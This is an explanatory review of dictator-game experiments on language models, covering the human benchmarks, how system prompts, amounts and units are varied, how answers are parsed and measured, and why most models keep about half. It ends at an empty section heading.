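# Dictator-game experiments on language models with varied system prompts, amounts and units

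## The dictator game and how people play it

In the dictator game, a task from experimental economics, one player, the dictator, receives a quantity of something, usually money, and decides how much to give to a second player, the recipient, who has no say. Economists have run it with human volunteers since the 1980s, and researchers have recently run it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, a study from the University of Passau in Germany, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tell a model to assume that it has 10 dollars and add, "Decide how to distribute them between you and a participant." A model might answer that it keeps 7 dollars and gives 3. Because the participant cannot reward or punish the model's choice, Einwiller and colleagues read any gift as non-strategic, a sign of something like generosity,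 fairness or concern for the other person.

The 10 dollars are the endowment, which has an amount (10) and a unit (dollars). The fraction that the dictator keeps is the retained share. A dictator who keeps 7 dollars of 10 has a retained share of 0.7, and one who splits the money evenly has a retained share of 0.5. Economists often report the fraction given instead, which is one minus the retained share.

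### Where the game came from

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that people offer around 40 percent on average and that responders often turn down offers below 20 percent. If both players cared only about their own money, the responder would instead accept any positive amount, and the proposer, foreseeing this, would offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

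A proposer might offer 40 percent because they care about fairness, but a selfish proposer might make the same offer. Suppose a proposer with 10 dollars believes that the responder is sure to accept 4 dollars but has an even chance of rejecting 1. Offering 4 leaves the proposer with 6 dollars. Offering 1 leaves 9 dollars half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 4.50, so a selfish proposer would offer 4.

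In the ultimatum game, let *p* be the share offered and *a*(*p*) the chance that the responder accepts it. A selfish proposer chooses the *p* that maximizes their expected share, *a*(*p*) × (1 − *p*), which depends on how quickly the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The dictator game removes the responder's right to reject, so *a*(*p*) is 1 for every offer. The expected share is then 1 − *p*, which is largest when *p* is zero, so a purely self-interested dictator keeps everything. If a dictator gives anything, the reason must be something other than fear of rejection.

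Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, ran the earliest version of the dictator game because they wanted to know how common fairness is when nobody can enforce it. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide 20 dollars with an anonymous classmate who could not refuse. The students could either keep 18 dollars and give 2, or keep 10 and give 10. Seventy-six percent (122 students) chose the even split.

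That figure is high, probably in part because of the design. A student who wanted to give 5 dollars had to choose between giving 2 and giving 10. The experimenters also paid only eight pairs, drawn at random, so each student had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of payment, and keeping 18 dollars instead of 10 raised a student's expected payment by about 40 cents.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, tested whether fairness alone could explain proposers' offers by running the ultimatum and dictator games with and without real payment. They found that it could not, because the two games produced significantly different results when players received real money. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, describe a procedure in which dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, nobody knew who their partner was, and each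 dictator played once. In the version with 10 dollars, 79 percent of dictators gave something, but only 20 percent gave half, and the most common gift was 3 dollars. Bolton and colleagues also report that dictators behaved differently when dividing imaginary money than when dividing real money, which may matter for experiments on language models because the models are never paid.

Some dictator-game experiments change the rules. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the United States Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) let the second player refuse the offer, but a refusal gives the whole pot to the dictator. A selfish dictator is still predicted to offer nothing, because a refusal cannot hurt the dictator.

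### What people give

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-study of 25 years of published experiments, has become the usual human benchmark. The average gift across its 616 experiments was 28.3 percent, according to *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024), which means a mean retained share of about 0.72. Capraro and colleagues found a similar average gift of 30.6 percent in their own collection of 94 standard dictator games.

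Most dictators do not choose a split close to the average, in which the dictator keeps about 72 percent. Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution of choices for 41 studies, and it has three peaks: 34.7 percent of dictators gave nothing, 25.9 percent gave exactly half and 8.5 percent gave everything. All other splits together make up the remaining 31 percent, so the share who kept close to 72 percent must be smaller still.

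An invented example makes the point more sharply. Take 100 dictators, of whom 44 keep everything and 56 split evenly. Their mean retained share is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72, the same as the human benchmark, and not one of them keeps 72 percent. (The 1994 experiment is a partial exception to the pattern, since a gift of 3 dollars in 10 was the commonest choice there.)

Why should people bunch at nothing and at half? One account, which *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) draws from work by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, starts from a social norm of splitting evenly. A dictator who gives less than the norm requires pays a psychological cost, and the cost depends on the size of the shortfall and on how strongly that person is inclined to follow rules. In the simplest version the cost grows in proportion to the shortfall. A dictator who gives a share *p* below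 one half then gets

(1 − *p*) − *k* × (0.5 − *p*),

where *k* is the person's inclination to follow the rule. Each extra cent given costs one cent of money and saves *k* cents' worth of discomfort. When *k* is below 1, the best choice is to give nothing. When it is above 1, the best choice is to give half. Nobody lands in between, even if *k* varies smoothly from person to person. Real dictators do sometimes land in between, and a few give everything away, so this version is too simple. Still, it accounts for the two largest clusters with a single rule that people hold with different strength.

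The benchmark also averages over very different procedures. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, recounted by Bolton and colleagues, dictators put their gifts into envelopes so that even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Two thirds gave nothing and fewer than 6 percent gave half. Capraro and colleagues cite six games in which the dictator could only give everything or nothing, and in which the experimenters changed a single verb in the description of the options. Only 5 percent of people made the altruistic choice when the verb was "boost", compared with 29 percent when it was "steal", although the money at stake was identical.

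According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust, with one important exception: the effect of allowing dictators to take money from the recipient as well as give it. People tend to give a smaller share when the endowment is larger, so the 28 percent figure is a useful reference point but not a constant. Economists also still dispute whether giving in this game measures altruism at all.

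### How a language model becomes a player

A language model plays the game by producing text. Its developers have trained it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a number. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

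The model's input usually has two parts, a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, which in a commercial product come from the developer or the company that deploys the model. The user prompt contains the task. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the system prompt describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player. The user prompt contains the instruction to divide 100 dollars and output only a whole number, the amount for the other player. Einwiller and colleagues use "You are a helpful assistant." as their default system prompt and put the 10-dollar task in the user prompt. No money changes hands in either case, and the "decision" is only the words or digits that the model outputs.

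A setting called temperature controls how much those words vary from one run to the next. Polachek and colleagues explain that a low temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, while a high one gives less probable tokens a better chance. Suppose that, when naming the amount to keep, a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "5", 0.20 to "6" and 0.10 to "7". At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities as they are. At any other temperature *T*, it raises each of them to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

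| Temperature | Keep 5 | Keep 6 | Keep 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is almost always "5". Einwiller and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, the default of the service they used to access the models, and Polachek and colleagues used each model's own default.

It makes sense to put the same question to one model a hundred times, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model splits evenly in 95 runs out of 100 or in only 60. Researchers can estimate that rate from repeated runs, provided that each query starts with no record of the earlier ones. They couldn't do this with a human dictator, who would remember the previous round. Einwiller and colleagues wrote the task in ten wordings and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. Polachek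 and colleagues queried each model 150 times per condition.

A hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people, because they vary for different reasons. Each human dictator usually decides once, and much of the spread comes from differences between people. A model's answers vary because of random sampling and, where the experimenter varies it, the wording of the prompt. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation from sampling, but no comparable setting removes the differences between people.

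### Simulating people and describing a model

Some researchers run these experiments to learn about people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that language models are "implicit computational models of humans" because of how developers train and design them. On this view, an economist can give a model an endowment, information and preferences and watch what it does, much as economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person. Polachek and colleagues test whether models are good enough for such work. They took the instructions from an ultimatum experiment in villages in Northeast India, adapted them for the dictator game, and compared the models' ultimatum offers with the villagers'. In one version of the ultimatum prompt, they told the model to imitate human behaviour.

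Capraro and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 the instructions from past experiments and asked it to forecast the choices of 1,000 people rather than play the game itself. For the standard dictator game, it forecast an average gift of 42.4 percent, about 12 percentage points above what people had actually given.

Other researchers want to know about the model itself. Cook and colleagues say that language models do not want anything, but that training leaves them with behavioural tendencies similar to preferences, which they use the dictator game to measure. Einwiller and colleagues share this interest and are thinking of future systems that will make decisions with less human involvement. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, draws much the same distinction between studies of the values inherent in models and simulations of human behaviour.

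Simulating people and describing a model call for different experiments. A simulation has to reproduce the variety among people, so researchers often add a persona, which instructs the model to answer as a particular person. One persona in Cook and colleagues' experiments is a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. It is doubtful that personas make a simulation realistic, since Ma varied them in dictator games and found that a human-like identity does not by itself produce human-like behaviour. When the aim is to describe the model, a persona is useful mainly for testing how easily the answer changes. The description also needs a baseline without a persona, system prompts like those in ordinary use, and several neutral wordings of the task, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. Einwiller and colleagues designed their study along these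 lines.

The same data can also be judged differently depending on whether a study uses the model to simulate people or describes the model's own behaviour. A simulation should reproduce the human distribution of giving. A model that keeps exactly half in all hundred runs does this poorly, since only about a quarter of human dictators keep half, but its behaviour under those conditions is very easy to describe. A model that gives away 28 percent every time would match Engel's average and still be a poor simulation, because it would miss both the people who give nothing and the people who give half. A description uses the human distribution only for comparison, so a model that departs from it has not failed.

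## How a model's retained share is measured

A model answers the dictator game in words, and the experimenter turns its answer into a number:

retained share = kept / (kept + given).

The retained share is the amount the model keeps divided by the sum of the amounts it keeps and gives away. This puts 10 dollars, 10 bitcoin and 10 kilograms of rice on the same scale, from 0 for giving everything away to 1 for keeping everything. The formula also produces a share when the two amounts don't add up to the starting amount. If a model has 10 dollars, keeps 5 and gives 4, its retained share is 5/9, or 0.56, and the researcher must decide whether to count that answer.

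### From prompt to number

Einwiller and colleagues start from a template with two empty slots, one for the amount and one for the unit. They wrote the template's ten wordings by hand. Other researchers let a language model generate the rephrasings, but Einwiller and colleagues doubt that these stay neutral, since the model samples them partly at random.

One observation then takes four steps:

1. The software fills the slots with, say, 10 and $, puts the system prompt in front, and sends both to the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.
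2. The model answers in free text, with or without an explanation.
3. The software sends that text back to the same model, with an instruction to reduce it to JSON, a structured format that a program can read. The JSON records how much the model kept and how much it gave, or that it refused.
4. The software discards refusals, malformed JSON and impossible values, and computes the retained share from the rest.

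Researchers call step 3 "LLM-as-a-judge" because a language model reads the answers in place of a human coder. The 100 answers per condition, ten for each wording, are an upper limit.

Einwiller and colleagues test eight models and refer to each by a short name. These names can mislead because several of the models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. For example, "Claude" refers to Claude 3 Haiku.

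| Short name | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | deepseek-chat-v3-0324 | DeepSeek |
| Claude | claude-3-haiku | Anthropic |
| Grok | grok-3-mini-beta | xAI |
| Gemini | gemini-2.0-flash-001 | Google |
| Gpt | gpt-4.1-mini | OpenAI |
| Llama | llama-3-70b-instruct | Meta |
| Qwen | qwen-2.5-7b-instruct | Qwen (Alibaba) |
| Mixtral | mixtral-8x7b-instruct | Mistral AI |

Each of the three variables takes eight values:

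| Variable | Default | Values |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | An empty prompt, three very short ones, and the long prompts of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini |
| Amount | 10 | Low and high whole numbers, "special" numbers, and numbers with 10 and 20 decimal places |
| Unit | $ | Several currencies, some written in more than one way ("BTC" and "Bitcoin"), liters of water, kilograms of rice |

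The four long system prompts come from a public GitHub collection, and the researchers removed variable parts such as the current date. The files are named after DeepSeek R1, Claude 3, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but three of these versions are not in the table of models. For example, the Grok prompt given to Grok 3 mini was meant for Grok 2.

### One variable at a time

The researchers vary the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, keeping the other two at their defaults. When they vary the system prompt, for example, the amount is 10 and the unit is dollars.

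Three variables with eight values each have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. If each list of eight includes the default, varying one variable at a time tests 8 + 7 + 7 = 22 of them, about 4 percent. Testing all 512 on eight models would take up to 409,600 answers instead of 17,600, and each answer needs a second query to judge it.

The price is that the study cannot detect interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Suppose a model had these mean retained shares:

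| | 10 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Long system prompt | 0.40 | not measured |

If the two effects add, the retained share in the empty cell is 0.30. It could also be 0.50, if the long prompt makes the model more cautious with large sums, or 0.10, if it makes the model more generous when there is more to give. The other three cells are equally consistent with all of these values. The same problem arises with units. Switching from 10 dollars to 10 bitcoin changes the word and also makes the endowment worth far more. Keeping the value at 10 dollars would require changing the amount and the unit together, which this design doesn't include.

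*How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* elicited language models' preferences over 50 outcomes in different deployment contexts and calculated exchange rates between the outcomes, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. Changing the context shifted these rates by a median factor of 2.47. The rates would not have changed if context had scaled the value of every outcome equally, so it must have affected some outcomes more than others. The study did not use a dictator game, but its results are a reason not to assume that a system prompt's effect at 10 dollars carries over to other endowments.

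### How much a hundred answers are worth

The hundred answers come from only ten wordings, and answers to the same wording may resemble one another, which would make them less informative than a hundred independent answers. Let *r* be the correlation between two answers to the same wording. It is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if each wording always produces its own fixed answer, in which case nine of every ten repetitions add no information.

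The effect on precision follows from a short calculation. Let each answer have variance σ². The sum of ten answers to one wording has variance 10σ² + 90*r*σ², because ten answers form 90 ordered pairs and each pair contributes *r*σ². Adding up ten independent wordings and dividing by 100 gives an average with variance σ²(1 + 9*r*)/100. An average of *N* independent answers would have variance σ²/*N*, so the hundred answers are worth

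*N* = 100 / (1 + 9*r*)

independent ones. The last column below shows what this means for a model that splits evenly in half of its answers, using the usual approximation for a 95 percent margin of error.

| *r* | Effective sample | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | ±10 |
| 0.1 | 53 | ±14 |
| 0.5 | 18 | ±23 |
| 0.9 | 11 | ±30 |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 |

More repetitions would barely help. With ten wordings, the effective sample can never exceed 10/*r*, which is 20 at *r* = 0.5, and ten repetitions of each wording already give 18. A hundred wordings asked once each would use the same number of queries and give an effective sample of 100, although it is hard to write a hundred neutral versions of one sentence by hand.

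Einwiller and colleagues do not report *r*, which surely differs between models. They write that Gemini's splits varied starkly with small changes of wording, while those of DeepSeek and Claude hardly changed. Experiments on other tasks give mixed evidence. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of models acting without detailed instructions in public-service scenarios, ran each wording ten times. In the education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. If those three prompts were a random sample of wordings, *r* would be about 0.7, and a hundred answers would give about as much information as 14 independent ones. This is an extreme case, and the estimate is based on only three wordings.

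*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found much less sensitivity to wording. The researchers asked models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolor or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain on both. After discarding any rewording that either of two judges rejected, they compared 262 original prompts with their rewordings and detected no statistically reliable shift in any of the four models. Their confidence intervals treat prompts from one family as a cluster, which is the kind of correction a design with ten wordings needs.

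The formula overstates the uncertainty for some purposes. It treats the ten wordings as a sample from all the ways one might put the question, but a researcher who cares only about these ten can count every repetition as a separate observation. The formula also applies to a single average, while Einwiller and colleagues are mostly interested in differences between conditions. They use the same ten wordings throughout, so if one wording always lowers the retained share by 0.1, that 0.1 cancels when they compare two system prompts wording by wording. A wording's effect fails to cancel only to the extent that it varies with the system prompt.

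However, they do not make that comparison. They publish plots without statistical tests, confidence intervals or effect sizes (figures for how far the retained share moved). When they call a change "significant", they are judging from the plots by eye. This makes some of their findings unclear. For example, they list Llama among the models that two of the long system prompts made more generous, but a few sentences later they say its splits did not change significantly across system prompts.

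### Averages and plots

The mean retained share can hide different patterns of behavior in models, as it can in human dictators. A model that always keeps half averages 0.5, as does one that alternates between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, can also mislead. The second model, which keeps either everything or nothing, has a median of 1 if it keeps everything in 51 of 100 runs and a median of 0 if it does so in 49. A researcher therefore needs to look at the whole distribution.

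The usual tool is a box plot, which draws a box around the middle half of the answers and marks distant answers as outliers. It works badly for models that often give the same answer. If 60 of 100 answers are 0.5, 20 are 0.3 and 20 are 0.6, the middle half is all 0.5, so the box shrinks to a line and the plot marks the other 40 answers as outliers, although they are not unusual.

Einwiller and colleagues use letter-value plots instead. These also start with a box around the middle half of the answers, then add narrower boxes that extend to the middle three quarters, the middle seven eighths and so on, until only a chosen fraction remains outside (10 percent in this study). In the example, the second box would reach from 0.3 to 0.6, showing that many of the answers lie away from one half.

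Different sets of answers can still produce identical letter-value plots. Suppose one model gives 50 answers of 0 and 50 of 1, and another gives 26 answers of 0, 48 of 0.5 and 26 of 1. In both sets the middle half runs from 0 to 1 and the usual calculation puts the median at 0.5, so the plots are the same, even though only the second model ever splits evenly, which it does almost half the time. A table of counts would separate them. The plots also pool the ten wordings, so a reader cannot tell whether a model varies from one run to the next or gives a fixed answer to each wording, a distinction that determines *r*.

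Temperature also affects the spread. In *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing models' social behaviour, Morge ran a 100-dollar dictator game 30 times at each of several temperatures and found that the splits varied more as the temperature rose. Einwiller and colleagues ran all eight models at 1.0. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists the developers' default as 0.3 for the DeepSeek model that both studies used and 0.7 for the Qwen model. Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to how consistently their models chose in a series of budgeting tasks. The setting may therefore have little effect on the average split, but it is more likely to distort comparisons of how erratic the models are, because 1.0 is further from the default for some models than for others.

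### A model that reads its own answers

Each model acts as its own judge. The judge only has to find two numbers in a short text, so there is little room for the favouritism that might arise if a model were grading its own essay. Einwiller and colleagues say they left out a panel of several judges to keep the first version of their method simple.

Because each model has a different judge, differences in judging error can look like differences in generosity, for example if Qwen's small model misreads more answers than DeepSeek's large one. The most likely mistake is to confuse what the model kept with what it gave. This doesn't change the result for an even split. But if a model always keeps 7 dollars out of 10 and the judge swaps the numbers in a tenth of the answers, the mean retained share falls from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and a tenth of the splits are wrongly recorded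 as generous ones, with a retained share of 0.30. Such errors are therefore more likely to distort findings about the models that don't split evenly than the finding that most models do.

A model might respond as if the prompt were a request for advice and write, "You could keep 7 dollars and give 3." The judge then has to decide whether "you" means the model or the user.

A researcher could instead apply one parser to all models, either a separate language model or an ordinary program that looks for numbers in fixed positions. An ordinary program behaves identically every time but can fail on harmless variations in formatting. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), which studies yes-or-no style answers, a strict parser worked for two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B, on the standard prompt but failed on an altered one. A more relaxed parser, which accepted a line number before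 the final answer, recovered the results.

Those two failures matter for the dictator game because they depended on the prompt. If a new system prompt led a model to write its answers as a numbered list and the parser rejected lists, the researcher would lose answers in that condition only, and might mistake the loss for a change in behaviour. The easiest safeguard is for a person to read a sample of answers from every model and condition and report how often the parser was right. Einwiller and colleagues report no such check.

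### Prose, numbers and menus

Many studies ask for a number, as in the 100-dollar task of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, so an ordinary program can read the answer and no judge is needed. The model keeps whatever it does not give, so the two parts always add up to the total. When a model outputs only a number, a researcher with access to its token probabilities can read the distribution of answers from them instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

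Asking for a number can also make the retained share misleading. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model divides a pot of 5 to 15 dollars and picks its gift from a list of whole-dollar amounts. Six of the eleven possible pots are odd, so the model cannot split them evenly. When the pot is 5 dollars, a model that gives as close to half as it can has a retained share of 0.4 or 0.6, which a reader might mistake for generosity or greed.

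Requiring a number-only answer also prevents the model from writing an explanation before it decides. A model that first writes three sentences about fairness chooses its number with those sentences in its input as well as the prompt. The same model can therefore produce different splits in the two formats, and neither is obviously the true one.

*PyGAAMAS* shows that the format of the answer can change the share a model keeps. Asked to divide $100, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 kept a median of $50. When Morge asked it to write its strategy as a Python program instead, the program kept about 70 percent. The other models' programs split the money evenly. Perhaps a request for code leads the model to draw on textbook examples of players who maximize their own payoff, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

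Wang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how far the details of an experiment affect its outcome. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B play the dictator game and collected 100 valid answers per condition. In the baseline, the model could give any number of dollars from 0 to 100, and it marked its answer with double square brackets so that a program could find it. GPT-4o gave 50 dollars every time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly more than the human players they were compared with.

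The researchers then changed one feature at a time. In one arm they assigned 14 personas, covering gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. In the other they had the models choose from 21 options in steps of 5 dollars instead of giving any number. They made the same changes to four other decisions: both roles in the ultimatum game, a game about contributing to a common fund, and a game about risk. For each combination of model, decision and condition, they tested whether the mean answer differed from the baseline, correcting for multiple tests.

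Personas changed the answer significantly in 35.7 percent of tests, and the menu did so in 55 percent. Both figures pool all five decisions, so neither is specific to the dictator game. Across the five decisions, the rate for personas ranged from 12.5 percent for the common fund to 51.8 percent for responders in the ultimatum game, so personas had a significant effect in 7 to 29 of the dictator game's 56 tests.

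The menu's lead over personas is uncertain. It rests on 20 tests, of which 11 were significant, and the difference between the two rates has a p-value of 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The percentages also count how often an answer changed, regardless of how much. Still, the size of the menu's effect is surprising, because the options included 50 dollars, so a model that favoured an even split could have chosen one.

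Wang and colleagues recommend "open-ended" answers based on these results, meaning a freely chosen number rather than a choice from a menu. They did not test free prose answers, which the Passau study collects.

### Missing answers

Some models decline to play. Wang and colleagues quote one reply from earlier research, "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment." Of the 12 published experiments on language models they reviewed, only four reported the proportion of invalid answers. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid answers and kept asking until they had enough valid ones, and they advise researchers always to publish the proportion. Einwiller and colleagues discard invalid answers without replacing them and don't report the number, so readers cannot tell how many answers a given distribution contains.

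Dropping refusals does more than shrink the sample if they are more common under some wordings or conditions than others, which may well be the case. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) challenged models' answers in five phrasings meant to be equivalent. Models abandoned their answer 0.9 percent of the time with one phrasing and 25 to 30 percent of the time with three others. In most of these cases, the model was objecting to the premise. Told that its friends disagreed, for instance, a model would reply that it had no friends. A model told to assume that it has 10 dollars could object similarly, and some wordings may prompt this objection more often than others.

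Selective refusal can make a system prompt appear to change a model's retained share when it hasn't changed how the model splits the money. Suppose a model keeps 0.5 under five of the ten wordings and 0.3 under the other five, for a mean of 0.4. A new system prompt then makes it refuse whenever it sees one of the second five. The software discards those answers and the mean rises to 0.5, so the model appears to have become less generous. The mean rose only because the model stopped answering half the questions, which is a separate finding.

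Researchers can guard against this by reporting the refusal rate for each wording and condition next to the distribution of splits. They can also compare two system prompts using only the wordings that the model answered under both.

### Counting hedges and reasons

Einwiller and colleagues chose free prose partly to examine how models explain their decisions. They count epistemic markers, such as "I think", "potentially" and "definitely", which indicate how firmly the writer commits to a statement. Their list of these comes from a collection of broadcast debates. They also count discourse markers, such as "because" and "therefore", which connect a claim to its support. That list comes from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a body of text in which linguists have labelled such connections. Finally, they count if-clauses as a sign that the model is weighing options.

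DeepSeek used more discourse markers, and a wider variety of them, when it proposed an even split than when it favoured one side, whichever system prompt it received. It also used a broader range of epistemic markers than the other models. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that the variety in DeepSeek's answers points to "deeper reasoning".

The counts show that DeepSeek writes differently and justifies its even splits more explicitly, but they do not establish that it reasons more deeply. Long answers contain more connectives than short ones, and the researchers do not say whether they adjusted for length. A 200-word answer with six connectives has a higher count than a 50-word answer with two, but a lower rate (three per hundred words against four). Counts also do not distinguish between reasons, since "I give half because that is fair" and "I keep it all because nobody can stop me" each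 contain one "because".

If a model states the split in its first line and then explains it, the explanation cannot have influenced the number. Counting markers over the whole answer therefore mixes explanations written after the decision with reasoning that came before it.

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had eight models reason step by step in dictator games and related tasks. They labelled the values stated in each sentence, such as fairness and self-interest, and estimated how each value was related to the final decision. A generous choice was more likely when the reasoning referred to altruism, fairness or cooperation, and less likely when it referred to self-interest or competition. Counting connectives could not have shown this relationship. Leng and Yuan add that words such as "self-interest" are labels for statistical regularities in the text and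 do not imply that a model has genuine intentions.

Even if a model's written reasoning predicts its split, the reasoning may not have caused it. A prompt that mentions sharing might lead a model both to write about fairness and to give half, without the sentences about fairness affecting the amount. A researcher could test this by deleting the sentence about fairness from the reasoning, or replacing it with one about self-interest, and letting the model continue from there to a new split. If the split stays the same, the sentence probably didn't produce it.

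## Why models tend to split evenly

Einwiller and colleagues found that most models in the Passau study typically keep about half of the endowment, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. Human dictators keep about 72 percent on average.

When the models departed from an even split, they usually gave more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the endowment, which few people do. DeepSeek and Claude almost always gave half. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the other models did, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment it gave more than people did.

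Einwiller and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the even split, including biases from training, a lack of self-interest or goals, and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. They add that these are hard to isolate. Other experiments help somewhat, mainly by showing when the even split disappears.

### Newer models

Some of the Passau models were already old when the study appeared. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026. The benchmark measures how closely models reproduce human behaviour, and one of its tasks is a dictator game with 100 dollars. The system prompt describes the model as a player in an economics game, and the model states how much it gives the other player.

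Huang and colleagues compare the models' gifts with those of people who played on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. If a model always gives the same amount, the distance is the average gap between that amount and what each person gave.

All nine proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had a distance of 25.8. These models almost certainly gave one fixed answer nearly every time, because nine different mixtures of answers would be very unlikely to produce the same figure.

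That answer is probably 50 dollars. The Passau results make an even split far more likely than giving nothing, as does Wang and colleagues' very similar task, in which GPT-4o gave exactly 50 dollars every time. The distance alone doesn't establish this, because a model that always gave nothing would have a distance equal to the average human gift. That average is about 28 dollars per hundred in Engel's meta-study and could be a little lower on MobLab.

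The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were less uniform. DeepSeek V3.2 came closest to the human players, with a distance of 13.7, so it must have given other amounts as well. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, had a distance of 26.2, no better than the proprietary models.

The proprietary models can split unevenly. In another task, Huang and colleagues listed a person's choices in earlier rounds of the dictator game and asked for the next one. The nine distances fell to between 1.6 and 8.6, presumably because the models continued the pattern in the prompt. They therefore seem to split evenly when the prompt gives them little other guidance.

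### Playing Player A and advising Player A

Cook and colleagues ran the most detailed investigation of why models split as they do. They collected about 120 dictator-game answers from each of ten open-weight models, and they described the game in three ways:

- In the adviser version, the model helps "Player A" choose a share *p* to offer to "Player B". The prompt adds a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible.
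- In the Player A version, the description is the same, but the model is told that it is Player A, and the reminder is gone.
- In the first-person version, the model divides the pot with the user ("between us").

Cook and colleagues also varied the size of the pot and whether the model had to explain its answer. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each change. The table shows their estimates converted into the share a model keeps when it gives no explanation, leaving aside the size of the pot.

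| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Plays against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
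| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour an equal split. The pattern is clearest in the middle column, where eight of the ten models keep between 46 and 56 percent. Only four keep a share in that range when they play against the user, and five recommend keeping nearly everything when they act as advisers.

Llama 4 Scout shifts the most, giving away about 0.01 of the pot as an adviser and 0.46 when it plays against the user. Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that the role matters, but the reminder about points appears only in the adviser version. A model that recommends giving nothing after that reminder may just be following instructions. Separating the effect of the role from that of the reminder would require an adviser version without the reminder and a player version with it.

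Some of these averages also combine very different answers. Scout and Maverick tended to alternate between offers near zero and near half. Mistral Small 3.1 kept an average share of 0.84 against the user, which is what it would keep if it split evenly in about a third of its answers and kept everything in the rest.

Player B can refuse the offer in Cook and colleagues' game, but Player A then keeps the whole pot. Some models still explained their offers as if a refusal could hurt Player A, as it would in the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent partly on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3, which offered nothing or almost nothing, wrote that it was betting the other player would accept something over nothing. Some of the generous offers in the table may therefore be a sensible strategy for the ultimatum game. The Passau prompt avoids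 this problem because it doesn't mention an offer that anyone could refuse.

Gemma 3 did respond to one change in the rules. Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which Player A divides the pot and Player B chooses which part to take. A selfish Player A should divide the pot equally, since Player B would take the larger part. Gemma 3, which kept everything when sharing wasn't in its interest, divided the pot equally in this game, as did the seven other models that played.

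### How much fairness an even split implies

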